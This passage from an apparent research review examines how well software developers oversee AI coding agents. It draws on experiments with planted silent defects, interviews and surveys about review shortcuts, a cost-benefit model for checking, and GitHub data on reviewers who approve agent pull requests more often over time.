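Programmers could also find the defect by reading the code, since "refunded" shouldn't be on the same line as "cancelled". Billing was the easiest of the six tasks, perhaps because the brief explicitly distinguishes the kinds of charge and most people know what a refund is. In the conflicts task, the whole defect is a `<=` that should be a `<`. Some common programming exercises merge time slots that touch, so a participant who had practised on one of those might have thought the line was correct.

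### Confidence, thoroughness and time

In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the silent defect (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had resolved it, averaging 4.30 against 4.12 in the first round and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second. An engineer's confidence in a change would therefore have been almost useless to a colleague judging whether it still contained a defect.

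Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found much the same in a larger experiment. They showed 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, short functions known to be correct. Each function came with an AI-generated assertion, a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition about the result is false. Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the wrong ones, and their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

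In a follow-up, ten more programmers talked aloud while they did the same kind of task. They often looked for an input that would break the assertion, but usually only after they suspected that something was wrong. This would explain the difference, because a wrong assertion may pass a quick comparison with the description, as a correct one does, unless somebody looks for a counterexample.

These results cast doubt on the idea that engineers can save effort by reviewing an agent's tests instead of its code. Although an assertion is shorter than the function it describes, people still accepted about half of the incorrect assertions.

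Perceived thoroughness was more informative than confidence. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants rated their thoroughness 4.14 on average when they resolved the silent defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The rating was useful mainly for comparing one person's tasks, because some people give higher ratings than others. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves almost a full point higher on the one they resolved. However, they gave the rating after the task, and people naturally feel thorough when they have just found a bug.

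Time on task has a similar problem. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time is a result of finding the defect, because people who find one also have to fix it and test the fix. The difference therefore doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have caught the missed defects.

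The assertion experiment gives a cleaner comparison because participants only had to give a verdict. Kaufman and Murali report that programmers took an average of 123 seconds when they correctly rejected a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. Careful checking seems to take longer, but here by about a quarter rather than a factor of two.

Participants in the programming experiment also wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded their heart and breathing. Neither device reliably indicated effective oversight. Across all the silent-defect tasks, people's eyes settled on fewer points per minute when they resolved the defect. But among the 16 people who resolved one defect and missed one, their eyes settled on more points per minute when they succeeded. The heart and breathing measures didn't distinguish successes from misses.

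Keyboard activity looked more promising. Participants were not typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they resolved the defect, and 43% on tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading and thinking, though they could have spent some of that time waiting for the agent to make repairs. Either way, counting keystrokes or clicks would be a poor measure of how well someone is checking.

### Skill in Python and experience with agents

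Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The six beginners resolved about 2 defects out of 12 and the seven advanced programmers about 8 out of 14, so a few different outcomes would change these percentages considerably. In the assertion experiment, which had more than twice as many people, Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience or Python expertise predicted accuracy.

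Both results may be right. Skill could matter more for finding a silent defect in a whole function than for judging an assertion that is already on the screen, because finding the defect often requires inventing a test and knowing what it should return. Alternatively, the proficiency effect may be partly luck, since it only narrowly passed the usual test for statistical significance.

The experiment found no detectable difference in thoroughness or ability to find defects between participants who often delegated multi-step tasks to AI and those who rarely did. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who thinks heavy use of agents makes people careless, but it gives little support to the hope that engineers will learn to supervise agents just by using them. With 36 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

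### Better results in the second round

The programmers resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). If people checked less as they got used to an agent, they should have missed more in the second round.

They didn't check more often. About 91% of tasks involved some extra checking in both rounds. The improvement came later in the process:

| Stage reached | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
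|---|---|---|
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Resolved it, by any route | 10 | 18 |

Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that participants both aimed their checks better and interpreted the results better. The evidence for better interpretation is stronger. Among tasks where participants had produced revealing evidence, they recognised the defect in 11 of 15 in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. After the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks, the improvements in recognition and resolution were statistically significant, but those in the two earlier stages were not.

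The feedback between rounds most likely caused the improvement. One participant, who had expected to do well on all three tasks but failed one, suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly from then on. But everyone received feedback, so the experiment can't separate its effect from the effect of practice with the interface. Confidence on silent-defect tasks barely changed, falling from 4.17 to 4.09, so participants got better at finding defects but not at knowing when they had missed one.

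Participants may also have learned that defects were common. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues studied this in visual search, where people miss a target more often when it is rare (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 2026). Students looked for a T among Ls, and only 10% of the ordinary displays had one. They found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always had a T and told them afterwards that it was there. A later experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone.

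Something similar could happen in code review, though it differs from searching for letters. Four of the six functions in the programming experiment had a defect, and participants learned halfway through that some of the solutions they had accepted were wrong. An engineer whose agent has produced fifty good changes in a row has much less reason to expect a problem in the next one. In that situation, the same participants would probably have a lower rate than they did in the second round.

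The improvement is evidence against the simple explanation that attention declines with every task. It is compatible with the finding by Catalan and colleagues that effort fell from planning to evaluation within a single task, because people could put less effort into evaluation every time and still improve from one task to the next. A single session also provides little evidence about habituation over months, when engineers seldom learn which of the changes they accepted were wrong.

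### After a visible failure

Some interviewees had said that a failure made them pay attention again. The experiment gave some indication of how long this lasts. Participants who met a silent defect right after a visible failure resolved 12 of 24 (50%), while those who had a correct task in between resolved 1 of 11 (9%). Chance alone would produce a gap this large slightly less than 5% of the time, and the gap remained after adjusting for task difficulty.

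Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure briefly restores scrutiny and that one success may be enough to end that scrutiny. They call the evidence suggestive, mainly because the second group had only six people.

Participants who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure resolved it 39% of the time. If a failure raises attention and the effect then fades, the second group should have fallen back to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. Most of the gap therefore comes from one very low number, which is another reason to be cautious. Six people who were weaker than average or unlucky could have produced it. The boost from a recent failure, from 39% to 50%, is modest.

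The paper's counts also differ by one task. The two groups total 13 successes out of 35 (37%), but the paper's overall figure for silent defects that followed a visible failure is 40%, which would be 14 successes. One more success in the second group would double its rate to 18%.

The idea itself is plausible and has a parallel in driving research. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 people in a simulator with an automated car and let them watch YouTube while it drove. In one part of the study, the car twice swerved hard towards the next lane for about 20 seconds. Eye tracking of 19 drivers who experienced this early in the drive showed that they watched the road more when the car failed, and less again as soon as it drove normally. The researchers had expected monitoring to decline slowly. Drivers went back to their videos before they fully trusted the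 car again.

Looking away quickly is more defensible in a car because the driver can see that the swerving has stopped, whereas a programmer can't see that an agent has stopped making silent mistakes. If attention fades as quickly with coding agents, a failed test would make people more careful mostly on the next piece of work, and a team couldn't count on last week's incident to keep them careful.

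### How far the results apply

The overall detection rate of 39% (28 out of 71) depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose. It would have been 46% without the conflicts task and 32% without the billing task. Dissanayake and colleagues say the aggregate findings are specific to the defects they sampled, so the rate isn't an estimate of how many silent defects programmers catch in general.

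The stakes were also low. One participant would have checked more in a serious task but "did not feel the need to put in as much effort" here. This may have been sensible, and it resembles the greedy allocation of effort in the Excel sessions. But the participants knew that researchers were recording them and that the checks were incomplete, which should have made them more careful than usual. It is unclear which influence was stronger.

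Most participants rated themselves intermediate, and nobody was working on a codebase they knew. A professional who has maintained a billing system for years would be more likely to think of refunds. But the functions were short enough to read in full, and professionals often supervise agents that produce far more material. In the first of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people missed small but consequential errors when they reviewed a verbose list of an agent's actions.

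As in the Excel study, every participant used an agent, so the experiment can't show that people would have made fewer of these mistakes by writing the code themselves.

The researchers planted these defects, but current agents also make such mistakes on their own in larger tasks. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to build 73 software features. Each feature grew over two to ten stages, and nobody told the agents whether earlier stages had worked. When a stage ended with the agent's own tests passing, the code passed the hidden tests for the new behavior only 52.7% of the time.

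Almost half of the apparent successes were wrong, similar to the share of check-passing functions that Dissanayake and colleagues had deliberately made defective. The rate was 29% when the previous stage was sound and 76% when the agent was building on an earlier failure. The changes were also large, with a median of 426 lines of source code in each stage's reference solution, so an agent writing one short function will probably go wrong much less often.

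A person reading the specification would have had a good chance of noticing many of these errors. Wang and colleagues examined 60 false passes in which the agent's tests had touched on every acceptance criterion and the failure didn't follow from an earlier failed stage. In 34 of them, the specification explicitly stated the first expectation that the code failed to meet.

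## How working developers decide what to check

In the Excel sessions and the booking-system experiment, researchers chose the tasks and participants had no further use for the code. Developers at work choose what to give an agent, know roughly how serious a mistake would be, and may have to maintain the result for years. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. They looked for heavy users at well-resourced companies, who were likely to know the agents' weaknesses. Most used an agent every day, and 12 worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work.

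### Oversight before, during and after a task

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four forms of oversight:

- control in advance, such as forbidding the agent to delete certain things or keeping a file of standing instructions about the project
- joint planning, in which the developer and the agent draft a plan and split the task into small pieces
- live monitoring, which means watching the agent work and stepping in when it goes wrong
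- later review, which includes reading the changes, running tests and asking for corrections

These categories partly reflect the interview questions, which covered what people did before, during and after a run. But they are useful because they include work missed by studies that only measure whether people read the finished code. A developer who writes "if the database is down, keep the record and tell the user" into the plan has dealt with a failure path before any code exists. How much this helps depends on how detailed the plan is. One participant complained that a high-level plan produces high-level code, and such a plan will usually leave out what to do when something fails.

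Participants rarely monitored agents live. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was because participants had already split their work into small tasks. In production software, a run typically lasted between a few dozen seconds and a minute, so people glanced at it or waited for the end. One participant also found that correcting an agent mid-run seldom got it back on track, so he would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

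Not watching seems reasonable under those conditions, because the developer can still properly review a small change after a one-minute run. Not watching an hour-long run is riskier, because the developer then has much more code to review afterward.

### Four shortcuts in later review

Participants talked most about later review. They found it hard because they understood the agent's code less well than their own and had to review the code again after each fix, in case the agent had changed something elsewhere. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four heuristics, or mental shortcuts, that participants used to cope. Each could miss the empty error handler in the customer-record function, which reports "Saved" even when the database is unreachable.

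Some participants treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. One (P16), who looked at the plan and the end result, said, "I don't care what it does in between." This fails when the agent departs from its plan, which agents frequently do. It can also fail when the agent follows the plan, because a line such as "handle database errors" is compatible with code that retries the insert, warns the user, or catches the error and does nothing.

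Another shortcut was to take passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer (P11) agreed on test cases with the agent and then looked at the results, because that was easier than going through the code. A failing test is good evidence of a problem, but the customer-record function would pass any test that saves a valid record to a working database. To catch the mistake, a test has to make the database fail and check that the result is not "Saved".

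P08 would go further and treat the source code as a black box, as long as people took full responsibility for the specification and the tests. That could work for failure paths if somebody listed all the important ones, but that is difficult, and reviewers can miss mistakes in tests, as programmers did with Kaufman and Murali's assertions.

Participants also skimmed. Before submitting code, P13 looked at each method's signature (its name, inputs and what it returns) and asked whether the method was needed. This is a good way to find superfluous code, but the customer-record function has the same signature whether its error handler retries, reports the failure or does nothing. Skimming is also poorly suited to finding omissions, since there is nothing on the screen to notice.

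Finally, developers trusted the agent when they were working with something unfamiliar. P15 had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Go is a good example of how reading every line can fail. Its functions usually signal failure by returning an error value, which the calling code has to check. A careless Go version of the customer-record function could contain just this line:

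```go
database.Insert(record)
```

The program discards the error and continues. An experienced Go programmer would ask what had happened to the error, but a newcomer could read the line carefully and see nothing wrong, because there isn't an empty handler to notice. Nothing in the interview suggests that P15's feature had this problem. Another participant gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but both agents may ignore outages if the prompt doesn't mention them.

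Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these shortcuts as "necessary adaptations". They draw on Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which holds that people with limited time and information look for a good enough option instead of the best one. The interviews support this explanation of why developers take shortcuts, but they don't show that the shortcuts are good enough, because nobody examined the code that participants accepted.

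### Developers who review every change

One participant in the study, P17, read all the code for serious software that is part of a larger system, rather than relying on shortcuts: "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Colleagues made decisions in meetings assuming that P17 knew exactly how the code worked. P17 also split tasks into chunks that could be tested independently, which makes reading everything more practical.

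Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, argue that this sort of care is normal among experienced developers. "Vibe coding" means describing what you want and trusting the AI's code without carefully reviewing it. The researchers watched 13 developers, each with at least three years of professional experience, work with agents on their own tasks for 45 minutes. Nine carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three let the agent drive the implementation and didn't necessarily read the code. The other wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain the existing program.

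The researchers also surveyed 99 experienced developers, whom they found through AI-related projects on GitHub. On average, respondents reported changing the agent's code about half the time, and none thought agents could replace human decision-making. But developers can change code often without reading all of it, so the survey is weaker evidence of how much they read than the observations are.

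The developers' experience doesn't explain why the two studies give such different impressions. Those Huang and colleagues observed had a median of nine years' experience, and 13 of the 17 in the Microsoft study had at least seven.

Familiarity with the task is a better explanation than the stakes of the project. The nine developers who reviewed every change were working within their expertise, although the paper contradicts itself about one of them. The three who didn't necessarily read the code were all working outside theirs. All five people working on production software, where the stakes are higher, reviewed every change, but so did four people working on research or side projects.

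This agrees with the interviews, where developers deferred to the agent on subjects they didn't know. The three developers on unfamiliar tasks still watched the program's output sceptically, two of them rejected packages the agent proposed installing, and one used a debugger on code that behaved incorrectly. These methods can find visible failures, but they will seldom show what happens when a database goes down.

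The methods of the two studies probably matter too. Developers thinking aloud in front of researchers may read more carefully than usual, while interviewees can describe habits from a whole year, including bad ones. The observed developers also gave the agent a median of only 1.8 steps per prompt, so each change was easier to review.

Reviewing every change is also a looser standard than reading every line, because a developer can open every changed file and only skim it. P11 in the Microsoft study went through the changed files one by one, as when reviewing colleagues' code, but also preferred test results to reading the code. A researcher could present P11 as an example of either careful control or shortcuts, depending on which answer they emphasised.

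The studies therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Huang and colleagues write that experienced developers "may not always read agent-generated code". They use "control" largely to mean planning the design, keeping tasks small and judging the results, and a developer can do all of that without running a failure path. They also didn't measure how many defects remained in the accepted code, and the booking-system experiment showed that people can miss silent defects while feeling confident.

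### What developers say in surveys

Huang and colleagues compare their result with a trial by Joel Becker, Nate Rush and others, in which 75% of 16 experienced open-source maintainers said they read every line of AI-generated code. The share is lower in surveys of broader groups. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh who use AI coding tools, about three quarters of them software engineers. A quarter of the respondents said they thoroughly read every line before running the code.

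In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty analysed 506 accounts from researchers who program, each describing one occasion when they had used AI for programming. Respondents answered the question "How did you determine if the output of the generative AI tool was acceptable?" in their own words. In *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe surveyed 162 people who vibe code, including 54 professional developers.

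| Survey | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Latif and colleagues | How people read AI-generated code before running it | 25% read every line thoroughly, 45% read it but expect to miss subtle errors, and 30% skim it or run it immediately |
| Latif and colleagues | Which methods people use to check it, with several answers allowed | 73% run it and check the output, 66% trace the logic in their heads, and 27% use unit tests |
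| O'Brien and colleagues | Which methods people mentioned for one occasion | 53% ran the code, 19% read it, and 3% used unit tests or a test suite |
| Fawzy and colleagues | How often professionals check AI-generated code before using it | About 45% always do |

Some of the variation comes from how the questions were worded. A list of methods reminds people of things they sometimes do, so it usually produces higher figures than an open question about one occasion. "Checking" code could also mean anything from a quick run to a full review. O'Brien and colleagues counted only what people explicitly mentioned, and they classified a phrase like "I tested it" as running the code unless the person mentioned something like unit tests. Almost 29% of the researchers who responded said elsewhere in the survey that they regularly used unit tests, so the 3% isn't the share who ever write them.

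The participants also differed between studies. Most of the researchers named ChatGPT as their main tool, and only 15 named Cursor or Claude Code, so their answers are little evidence of how people supervise agents. In the Bangladeshi survey, only about 11% of people with up to seven years of programming experience read every line, compared with about half of those with eight or more. This difference by experience could explain much of the gap between that survey and the studies of experienced developers.

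Fawzy and colleagues found that people who did more coding without AI also checked AI-generated code more often. After accounting for this and for how long and how much people had used vibe coding, they found that being a professional no longer predicted checking. People who still write code may be better at checking it, or people who enjoy working closely with code may do more of both.

Running the code was the most common check in both surveys that compared methods, and it works well for finding visible failures. Some researchers did this more cleverly, including one who ran the code on two small data files made so that the right answer was obvious. But running a program on ordinary data mostly tests the happy path. One respondent in Bangladesh described an AI-generated fix that silently disabled input validation, the code that rejects bad input. The program would still have appeared to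 work in a demonstration with valid input.

Nearly everyone in that survey (99%) had at some point accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. People who read more carefully reported this less often, with a correlation of −0.53. This suggests that careful reading may help, but both measures are self-reported. Careful readers may also differ in other ways, such as by giving the AI clearer instructions. Careless readers may be unaware of some of their bugs, in which case the true relationship would be stronger.

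The 203 developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues did use agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agent-generated code. Still, half required additional human review for high-risk changes, while 38% relied on automated tests or similar checks. For pull requests with a lot of AI-generated code, 57% paid more attention to whether the changes were unnecessarily large or complex, and only 7% reviewed them roughly the same way as any other.

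An earlier survey by Vella and Blincoe offers some evidence that checking takes up a growing share of engineers' work. Between October 2024 and April 2025, engineers reported a shift in their time from designing, writing and refactoring code towards reviewing, testing and debugging it. But the average rating for those checking tasks was 2.92, on a scale where 3 meant "about the same" amount of time as without AI. Checking's share seems to have grown mainly because engineers spent less time writing code.

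### When is a check worth the time?

Many developers check more carefully when a mistake would have worse consequences. Several developers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reviewed production code more rigorously than internal or experimental code. One participant in the Microsoft study was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demo. Among the developers Latif and colleagues observed, some set up their projects by hand because it is easier to avoid a wrong package version at the start than to track it down later.

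The comparison of costs and benefits for the Excel script also supports this behavior. As a general rule, a check is worth making if:

p × d × L > c

Here, p is the chance that the change has a defect, d is the chance that the check finds the defect if there is one, L is the loss that finding it avoids, in hours of work, and c is the number of hours the check takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of an agent's changes have a serious defect, a 15-minute check finds 40% of these defects, and each defect found saves 50 hours of work. The check then saves 0.05 × 0.4 × 50 = 1 hour on average and takes only 15 minutes, so the developer should do it.

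Now suppose that the developer notices only a fifth of the defects and so believes that p is 1%:

| | Actual value | What the developer believes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a defect (p) | 5% | 1% |
| Chance that the check finds it (d) | 40% | 40% |
| Loss avoided (L) | 50 hours | 50 hours |
| Expected benefit (p × d × L) | 1 hour | 0.2 hours |
| Cost of the check (c) | 0.25 hours | 0.25 hours |
| Decision | Check | Skip |

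The developer reasons correctly from what they have seen, but skips the check and loses an average of 45 minutes per change. Mishandled failures are especially likely to cause this error because the faulty code may run only during an outage months later, and the people who fix it may never tell the developer who accepted it.

The mistake can also sustain itself. A developer who ran the check on every change would find defects in 2% of them. Even if the developer took that for the full defect rate, the expected benefit would be 0.4 hours, enough to justify continuing. A developer who never checks sees only the defects that surface on their own, and concludes that checking isn't worthwhile. Two equally sensible people could therefore settle into opposite habits with the same agent. The one who skips the check would get a better estimate of p by occasionally checking a random change thoroughly.

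The formula applies to each check separately. Rerunning the existing tests takes almost no time, but if none of them makes the database fail, d is close to zero for the empty error handler. Disconnecting the database and trying to save a record might take ten minutes and would find that defect almost every time. For many changes, a few checks like this will be a better use of an hour than reading every line.

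The same reasoning partly supports developers who don't read code in an unfamiliar language. Reading it takes them longer and catches fewer errors, so c is higher and d is lower. But the agent's code is no more likely to be right, so this is only a reason to choose a different check, such as asking a colleague who knows the language.

L also depends on whose loss is counted. If a different team has to get up at night when the database fails, the developer who skipped the check bears little of the loss, so L may be much smaller for the developer than for the company. P17's colleagues reduced this gap by expecting P17 to be able to explain the code.

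Some reasons for skipping checks aren't rational under any of these values. One developer in Bangladesh accepted code he had doubts about because he didn't want to waste the tokens, the units AI companies charge by, that had been used to generate it. Those tokens were gone whether or not he kept the code. He could reasonably have considered the cost of generating a replacement, but he would have had to compare it with the cost of fixing the code later.

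Better agents lower p, which makes skipping the check more reasonable. If the other numbers in the illustration stay the same, the check breaks even at a defect rate of 1.25%. If a new agent lowers the rate from 5% to 1%, the check saves only 0.2 hours, and a developer is now right to skip it. At 3%, though, the check would still save 0.6 hours. A developer who had been checking every change would find defects in only 1.2% of them, estimate the benefit at 0.24 hours, and stop checking slightly too early.

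A better agent doesn't guarantee a lower p for each change, because developers may give it larger and harder tasks. If p is as high as in the FeatureArc tests, where almost half of the apparent successes were wrong, even a developer who notices only a fifth of the defects has good reason to check. However, checking a change of several hundred lines will take much longer than 15 minutes.

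## Reviewers of agent pull requests on GitHub

Code review on GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code, leaves a public record that researchers can follow for months, whereas there is usually no record when developers stop checking an agent's work at their own desks. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used this record to look for habituation, a decline in a person's scrutiny after repeated exposure to the same kind of item. They found that reviewers approved agent pull requests (those whose code a coding agent mainly wrote) more often, and commented on them less, as they reviewed more of them.

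### 400 reviewers over seven months

The data come from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by five coding agents, and cover January to July 2025. Yu and colleagues kept the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, which gave them 11,429 reviews. They compared each person's early reviews with the later ones, and divided each person's reviews into tenths to follow the trend in more detail.

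A GitHub review approves the pull request, requests changes or only comments. Reviewers can also attach inline comments to particular lines of code.

| Measure | Periods compared | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved | Early and late reviews | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that requested changes | Early and late reviews | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Median time from opening to review | Early and late reviews | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |
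| Reviews that approved | First and last tenth | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Inline comments per review | First and last tenth | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Both approval figures reflect the same gradual rise, which looks larger between the first and last tenths because those periods are further apart. The rise is small by the usual standards for effect sizes. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest didn't change. The median reviewer had only 17 reviews, so a single approval could move that person's early or late rate by more than ten points. The average across 400 people is therefore much more reliable than any individual's trend.

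The approval rate is also a share of reviews, not of pull requests. A reviewer who comments on a pull request twice before approving it has an approval rate of one third, compared with 100% for one who approves it immediately. The rate can therefore rise because pull requests go through fewer rounds of correction, which could mean that the code is better or that the reviewer asks for less.

### The comparison with human pull requests

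Yu and colleagues also collected 11,415 reviews of human pull requests from the same projects, to check whether reviewers were becoming more lenient in general. In January, people approved agent pull requests less often than human ones, at 30.7% against 37.8%. By June, the approval rate for human pull requests had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agent pull requests was about ten points higher.

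The gap was even wider in July, but that month had only 207 reviews of human pull requests, so June is the safer comparison. The monthly figures also compare whole groups rather than individuals. Although 728 people had reviewed both kinds of pull request, only 26 had enough agent reviews in both periods to compare each person's earlier and later reviews.

This is decent evidence against general leniency. But habituation and better agent code would both raise approvals for agent pull requests alone, so the comparison can't separate them. It also doesn't explain why approvals for human pull requests fell. Developers may have started giving agents the easy tasks and keeping the hard ones, which would raise the approval rate for agents and lower it for humans without anyone becoming less careful. The median size of agent pull requests stayed flat, but that doesn't rule this out, because one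 change can be much easier to review than another of the same size.

### Did reviewers get careless, or did the code get better?

Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the best explanation, mainly because of the fall in comments. They argue that reviewers who had rationally come to trust agents would approve more pull requests but inspect them just as closely. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote 0.48 fewer inline comments per review, while those whose rate barely changed wrote about as many as before.

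A careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong will also approve the change and have little to comment on, which weakens this argument. The share of reviews without an approval fell from 72.1% in the first tenth to 57.6% in the last. If only those reviews had inline comments, and the number of comments in each never changed, that alone would reduce comments per review by 20%. The actual fall was 22%. Some approvals do come with comments, so the rise in approvals probably explains less of the fall than this calculation suggests. Still, the fall in comments adds little to the evidence from the rise in approvals.

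In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) examined 10,104 inline comments by the same group of reviewers. Average length hardly changed, from 17.6 words in the first tenth to 17.5 in the last. Comments referred to specific code about as often, and the share that asked a question or proposed a change went from 73% to 71%. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but by these measures the quality of the comments held steady. This doesn't rule out habituation, because a reviewer could read half the pull requests properly and approve the rest with little scrutiny, and only those read properly would produce comments to measure.

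Reviewers were right to approve more of the agents' code if that code had improved. Improvement is plausible mainly because all four agents in the detailed analysis received updates during 2025, but Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality over time.

If product updates had caused the change, the date of a review should have predicted approval better than the number of reviews the person had already done. In a statistical model fitted separately to each reviewer, the number of reviews was the better predictor. But date and review count rise together for any one person, and 17 reviews are not many for separating their effects. Experience can also improve the code itself, since people who both instruct an agent and review its work will learn to give better instructions.

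Approval rates rose by 9.1 points for Copilot (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 12.3). The estimates for Devin (+3.8), Codex (+1.8) and Cursor (−1.4) were compatible with no change. But among people who reviewed more than one agent, the rises for Copilot, Codex and Devin were all around nine points. This suggests that something about the reviewers caused the rises, unless all three agents improved by a similar amount.

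The delay runs from the opening of the pull request to the review, so it includes nights, weekends and time in a queue. Nobody measured how long reviewers spent reading or how many other pull requests they had waiting, so workload is a plausible but untested explanation for the longer delays. Longer delays had no clear association with approval (a correlation of 0.08).

The modest rise in approvals is therefore well supported, but its cause is uncertain. An experiment could give the same set of changes, some with known defects, to people who have reviewed different numbers of agent pull requests. If the experienced reviewers missed more defects, that would be good evidence of habituation.

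### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers say they are stricter with agents' pull requests than with human ones. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. About 65% initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human ones, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. When part of a change remained uncertain, 44% would block an AI-authored pull request, compared with 19% for a human one.

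The survey result matches the GitHub figures for January 2025, when people approved agent pull requests less often, but not those for June. Reviewers may start out strict and relax with experience, or they may overestimate how strict they are. The survey ran later and covered different people, so it can't show whether either explanation is right.

Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no detectable effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

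Reviewers' scrutiny may depend on more than who wrote the code. Respondents to the same survey said they put more effort into AI-authored pull requests that had a limited scope, evidence of testing and a person who would take responsibility for the code afterwards (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 2026). If pull requests increasingly came with that evidence, some of the rise in approvals would be reasonable.

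### More agent pull requests now get a review

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) found a much more encouraging trend in the pull request histories of 2,860 public projects up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review. By February 2026, the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for human pull requests.

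Agarwal and colleagues present this as contrary to the habituation result. Both can be true, because the Carnegie Mellon figure measures whether any human review took place, while Yu and colleagues studied only reviews that did take place and how the same people's decisions changed.

Overall oversight could improve while individual reviewers get worse, if they review a larger share of pull requests. In a hypothetical example, reviewers at first review half of all pull requests and catch 40% of the serious defects in them, which is 20% of all serious defects. Later they review 88% of pull requests and catch only 30% of the serious defects in them, which is about 26% of the total.

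Approval rates could also rise simply because teams start reviewing routine changes that they used to merge without review, since more of the changes under review would then deserve quick approval. This probably explains little of the rise in the habituation study, whose data end in July 2025, before most of the growth in review. The data also can't show whether approval rates kept rising after that date.

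The high rate of unreviewed merges in 2025 came mostly from a minority of projects, some of which had very many agent pull requests. In the median project, nearly every merged pull request had a review, even early on.

Projects seem to have been selective about which agent changes they merged without human review. They merged 69% of test changes this way, compared with 41% of refactorings (changes to the code's structure that should not alter its behavior) and 25% of bug fixes. A team that merges tests unread won't know whether they cover cases where something goes wrong, though tests can seem harmless because they don't run in the finished product.

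### Who counts as the author?

A review is more valuable if somebody other than the author does it. The author of an agent pull request could be either the agent or the person who instructed it. That person's review is independent only if the agent counts as the author; otherwise, they are checking their own work.

Agarwal and colleagues grouped merged pull requests by who took part in the discussion. These figures are averages over the whole period, with each project counted equally, so the share without review is higher than the 12% for February 2026.

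| Who took part | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| No human reviewer | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |
| **Independent review, if the person who invoked the agent is the author** | **25.4%** | **48.0%** |
| **Independent review, if the agent is the author** | **65.5%** | **48.0%** |

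The last two rows add up the relevant groups. Both definitions cover the same pull requests and the same people, but agent pull requests get independent review about half as often as human ones under one definition and considerably more often under the other.

When reviewing failure paths, it seems better to count the person who invoked the agent as the author, since they will probably overlook the same cases in the review as in the request. But they are reading the code for the first time, so they may notice a strange empty error handler that they would have missed had they written it.

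*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) examined 6,819 accepted agent pull requests. In 6,337 of them (93%), the developer who had assigned the task to the agent also merged the result. Within this group, occasional contributors merged 19% of their pull requests without running any automated checks, compared with 11% for the projects' core developers.

### Comments that instruct the agent

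A human comment on a pull request isn't necessarily a judgement of the code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, also used AIDev, and separated comments that evaluate a change from commands to an agent such as "@coderabbit fix lint failure". (A lint failure is a complaint from a tool that checks code style and simple mistakes.)

Of 33,596 agent pull requests, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI tools, and 16% had visible human participation. Much of the difference in human participation between agent and human pull requests comes from which projects use agents. In projects that had both kinds in the data, people took part in 30.1% of agent pull requests and 30.8% of human ones.

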